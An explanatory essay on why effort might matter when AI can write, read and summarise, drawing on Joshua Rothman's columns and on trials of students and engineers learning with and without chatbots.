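The usual answer is that effort builds skill. Nobody needed the student's essay, but writing it made her better at writing. The Lamp's *The Electronic Rewrite Man* applies this to newspapers, after The Plain Dealer in Cleveland began using AI to write up stories. A paper that only wanted coverage could already print wire-service copy. So a paper that has its youngest reporters write short items must have another purpose, presumably to make them better reporters.

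You can also value effort for its own sake. Someone who enjoys crosswords wants to solve them herself, even if she doesn't think they sharpen her mind. The American Spectator's *When Effort Becomes Optional* combines this idea with the one about skill. It argues that washing machines and calculators got rid of drudgery, but AI also lets people avoid the struggles that produce "competence and meaning." A person could lose one of these without losing the other.

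Some acts seem to count only if a person does them. A juror who lets a chatbot pick the verdict hasn't done her job, even if the verdict is right.

The argument from skill holds only if somebody still needs the skill, which becomes harder to show each time AI improves. Those improvements don't affect the other two arguments, about the crossword and the jury.

Rothman's own views on effort are clearest in his interview with Poole, where he was talking about writing and philosophy rather than AI. He rereads his published columns, sees what he should have done and applies the lesson to the next one almost immediately, which illustrates the argument from skill. He also says he feels his intellectual life working when an idea he has struggled to understand suddenly becomes visible in something ordinary. A summary could have given him the idea, though probably not that moment. He is praising the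 result of the struggle, however, so this is only weak evidence that he values struggle for its own sake. He later gave a lecture on another of these arguments, that some acts need a person.

Rothman told Poole that Open Questions has "a nostalgia for college" built into it, a wish to return to a more carefree world of ideas. The title of his October column, "Should College Get Harder?", is therefore slightly surprising. Whether harder is better depends on what the work is for, which colleges haven't explained well. Timothy Burke, a historian who writes a newsletter about academia, thinks they should have been much clearer about why they assign writing, and he calls generative AI "to some extent a punishment" for putting off that explanation. He makes the same complaint about computer science departments that can't say what students learn from coding besides how to make computers do things.

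A.I. may do less harm than many people expected. The AAUP, the professors' association, quotes Carlo Rotella, an English professor at Boston College, who wrote well into one semester that the "A.I. apocalypse" hadn't happened yet.

### Reading without the text

Rothman's June column, "What's Happening to Reading?", applies the question to reading, which many people do for pleasure. He thinks readers could shift to texts altered by AI over the next decade or so. In the passage Longreads picked out, he compares reading such a text to downloading a Kindle sample before committing to a book. Readers might also switch between versions partway through. People already play podcasts at double speed, or quit a boring TV show and look up the ending on Wikipedia. He admits that as a writer he may not want this done to his work, but he expects the choice to belong to readers and their AIs.

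Stephen Witt, the biographer of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, had described something similar from a writer's perspective that April, on the same WNYC Studios program as Rothman. He said that perhaps 1 percent of his research ends up in a book, and that he has to guess what the median reader will want. An AI could make the book more technical for a reader it knew had ten years' experience in chip manufacturing, or simpler for a student. The nonfiction book might then become more like a database, he suggested, though he wasn't sure, because he thinks narrative matters a great deal.

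Rothman's own experiments with AI show where such rewriting already worked in 2025. He gave a chatbot five or six paragraphs of his prose and asked for the next one, and the result sounded like Wikipedia. But when he asked it to explain a microchip's clock cycle for a 12-year-old, he could hardly improve on the answer. A reader who only wants to know how a chip works seems to lose nothing by reading that version.

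By August 2026 at least one prominent reader, Axios publisher Nicholas Johnston, was doing something close to what Rothman had predicted. He described getting through his summer books with chatbots, which kept track of characters, explained themes and helped him with the old-fashioned prose of *The Last of the Mohicans*. Warner (2026), in *Let's Try to Not Become Huge Dopes*, accused him of deliberately eroding his own ability to read. But Johnston was using AI alongside the novel, which is milder than replacing it with a summary. Whether this eroded his ability depends partly on whether he would otherwise have read the novel unaided or not at all.

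Rothman doesn't think AI can take over reading completely. In a passage quoted in Cultural Snow's *About (the end of?) reading* (2025), he writes that AI "reads, but is not a reader." It has no motives of its own, and its interests at any moment depend on what someone asks. So it is useful for reading only where a culture of reading already exists, and it can't keep that culture going by itself. A person who has never read any history can get an AI summary of any history book, but she may not know which book to ask about or what to ask next.

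The linguist Naomi Baron has since written a book on the subject, *Reader Bot*. *Insights and Impact*, a profile from American University, where she taught, says it is a stretch to call what AI does reading. The profile begins with George Eliot, who told a friend that she wanted her readers to imagine and feel the joys and pains of people unlike themselves. A summary of *Middlemarch* can report what Dorothea feels, but Eliot hoped to affect her readers, and they have to experience that effect themselves.

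The economist Tyler Cowen has gone furthest in welcoming machine readers, announcing in January 2025 that he had begun "writing for the AIs." Rothman recounts his reasoning in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading*. Cowen reasoned that even famous writers are eventually forgotten, but an AI might not forget. Given enough of his text, it could build a model of how he thinks, and his descendants or future fans could talk to it instead of reading old books. So he started blogging about unremarkable parts of his life, such as ages four to seven, which might bore his present readers but would help an AI write a good biography of him.

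Even when he writes for AI, Cowen still needs his descendants and fans to be curious about him, and the AI can't be curious on their behalf. But a post can now be worth writing even if no person ever reads it. Cowen called Rothman's column "very good" and told the AIs he hoped they could get past The New Yorker's paywall.

Other readers took the same forecast in opposite ways. Longreads said it would be easy to see the column as an admission of defeat but more rewarding to see it as "a call to arms." Cultural Snow, a British blog, was gloomier. Its writer had just offered to recommend some books to an articulate teenager who wanted to know more about her country's history, and she visibly recoiled at the word. He thought the future Rothman describes may already be here.

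In Mind Matters' *The State of Reading in an AI World*, Peter Biles is gloomy too, but mostly about phones. He says his ability to sit with a book has dwindled since he first held a smartphone as a young teenager. Rothman also says that with YouTube and Netflix always within reach, a person who has begun to read must keep choosing not to stop. Biles worries that AI will make the original text matter less than the computer's summary of it.

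Rothman expects the people who read originals to be rare, but also to have insights that others lack and to "enjoy experiences others forgo." The insights support the argument from skill, while the experiences are closer to valuing reading for itself. He also expects being well-read to stop being a proxy for being educated or intelligent. That would remove one reason for reading hard books, which is to impress people, though other reasons may matter more.

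Writers disagree about whether reading is dying. Rose Horowitch argued in The Atlantic that Americans are probably reading more words than ever, but in fragments such as texts and captions, at the expense of longer works, according to Daily Nous' *The Demise of Reading?* (2026). She thinks people are losing the ability to comprehend and synthesize what they read. In *Not Post-Literate Yet*, Irmscher (2026) considers reports of the death of reading exaggerated, despite some discouraging surveys. In *Reading Is Not Dying*, Nwanevu (2026) thinks talk of a literacy crisis misunderstands how people read today. Part of the disagreement is over what should count as reading, and the spread of AI-made digests will make that harder to settle.

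### A song for one listener

If everyone gets a version of a book made to suit them, two friends who have both "read" it may have little to discuss. Rothman's essay "A.I. Is Coming for Culture" raises the same problem for music and art. He discussed it with the radio host Krys Boyd in October 2025, in the KERA interview *Will A.I kill imagination?* (2025). If AI writes a song for one listener, that person may not be able to share the experience of it with anyone else.

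In the podcast interview *The New Yorker's Josh Rothman on AI reconstructing culture*, Cory Corrine, host of The Intersect with Cory Corrine, wondered whether a fandom like Taylor Swift's Swifties or Lady Gaga's Little Monsters could form around AI-made music, and whether that would necessarily be bad.

A million people could love the same AI-made song, argue about it and play it at their weddings. Personalization, rather than the use of AI, might stop songs from being shared, and it would have the same effect if a human songwriter wrote a private song for every customer. AI matters because it makes private songs cheap enough for everyone to have them.

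The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in The New Yorker that work like the machine's song isn't art. As Jacobin's *The Robots Are Coming for Our Souls* (2024) summarizes his case, an artist draws on years of knowledge and experience to make choices that suit a specific context, and AI can't do that. But people make choices with AI too. Someone who generates a hundred images and throws away ninety-nine has exercised some judgment, though much less than a painter does.

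In *Proposals Toward the End of Writing*, published years before ChatGPT, the novelist Tony Tulathimutte (2016) lays out why people might prefer human authors. On this view, literature is a form of communication and readers feel connected to the author, so reading a computer-generated book would be "like dating a robot." He then asks why human authorship should get this preference. The comparison probably holds for a memoir, which loses its point if nobody lived the life, but it holds less well for a thriller that someone reads to pass the time on a plane.

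When Remnick asked Witt which jobs AI and robots would eliminate, Witt said "all of them," then wondered whether live theater and other in-person events might become more exciting. Theater is a good candidate to survive, because audiences come to watch people do something and to watch it together.

In an April 2026 lecture at Missouri University of Science and Technology, "What A.I. Can't Replace," Rothman gave his fullest list of what AI can't take over. His examples included taking responsibility, holding opinions and creating art, according to the university's announcement, *Joshua Rothman to speak at S&T on April 22* (2026).

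Responsibility is the strongest of these. If a computer sets a prison sentence and gets it wrong, the prisoner still needs a person who is accountable for the error, even if the computer makes fewer mistakes than judges do. Art is the most disputed, for the reasons above.

Opinions are harder to classify. A second announcement, Missouri S&T's *Joshua Rothman to speak on artificial intelligence April 22* (2026), refers to "opinion formation" rather than holding opinions. The difference matters because many people hold opinions they took from a parent or a newspaper, and they can easily take them from a chatbot too, but a chatbot can't give them an opinion they reached themselves.

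None of these examples depends on AI being bad at something, so they will still hold when better models appear. But they offer few ways to earn a living. Employers pay some people to take responsibility, a few to make art, and hardly anyone to have opinions.

### What happens to skill

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, such as a shopping list or a calculator. If the argument from skill is right and effort builds skill, people who offload that effort should do worse once the tool is gone, which researchers can test.

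Schools have faced something like this before. Education Next's *Of AI and Our Desire to Believe the Kids are Alright* describes a 2006 Time cover story in which the dean of Stanford's School of Education mocked the idea that students should still learn Civil War battles or the periodic table. "You can look it up on Google," she said. But students who look up a fact still have to do the thinking themselves, and a chatbot will do much of the thinking for them.

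*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), reports one of the largest trials, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced problems and then took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers assigned some classes to practice with only their books and notes, others with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group with a version of that chatbot instructed, with teachers' help, to give hints and not the answer.

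The table sets the average score of students without AI at 100 for each stage, so the other figures show how the two AI groups compared with them.

| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 227 | about 100 |

Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems, but on the exam they did 17 percent worse than classmates who had never had it. Many had asked it for the answers. The students also didn't realize that they had learned less, so they may not correct the problem themselves.

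The chatbot that gave hints more than doubled practice scores but had no measurable effect on exam scores. The trial took place in one school with a 2023 model, and students took the exam right after practice, so the results don't show what they remembered months later.

Adults at work can run into the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior software engineers. Each worked on tasks using a programming library new to them, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Those with AI averaged 50 percent and those without it 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

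The biggest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code is wrong. *We internalize so much by doing things slower and making mistakes*, a post on the software design blog Unsung, quotes the designer Roger Wong, who points out that debugging is the skill you need most when your job is to oversee AI-written code. That is a good reason to think programmers still need to understand code, at least while AI makes mistakes that people have to catch. Unsung suggests that part of the appeal of these tools may be "exercise without exercise," like the vibrating belt machines of the 1950s.

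Engineers in the AI group who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score much better than those who had it write the code. The engineers chose how to use it, however, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more.

The best-known study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people with scalp sensors as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. This is good evidence that they weren't very engaged with their essays, but not that they became worse writers. Only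 18 people came back for the final session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it, and that is too few to settle much.

AI can also help people learn. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-run physics class at Harvard. The 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and one in class, and learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. Their teachers had designed the tutor to take them through a problem one step at a time and supplied it with correct solutions. The trial covered only two lessons and included only Harvard students.

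Together, the trials suggest that the damage to skills comes from letting AI do the part of the work that people were supposed to learn from. A student can use AI heavily and still do that part herself, so concern about skills is no reason to avoid AI altogether.

The participants in all these studies had agreed to do the task, but Baron is worried about people who don't have to read. According to Marx (2026), in *Bots Put the Kibosh on Books*, she asks how far and how fast people's motivation to read for themselves might shrink. He also mentions a Microsoft study in which office workers reported that using AI greatly reduced the critical thinking their work required. The study didn't test their abilities, but it bears on motivation, because few people will keep doing a kind of thinking that no longer seems necessary.

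### What an exam can't measure

Suppose a tutor is so good that students learn all of mathematics with almost no effort and pass every exam without help. The argument from skill gives no reason to object. Someone who values effort for its own sake may still feel that the students have missed something, and no exam result could prove her wrong, because she already accepts that they can do the math.

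Researchers could instead ask whether people who do difficult things are happier. The answer would be worth knowing, but if effort matters only as a means to happiness, a machine that produced the same happiness more easily would be just as good. Someone who values effort for its own sake disagrees with that view of what makes a life go well, and she can learn from experiments only what she would give up by choosing effort.

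Experiments are no better at showing which acts need a person. If listeners in a blind test preferred a machine's love song to a person's, that would show that the machine writes good love songs, but a woman who had thought her husband wrote the song could still reasonably object that he hadn't.
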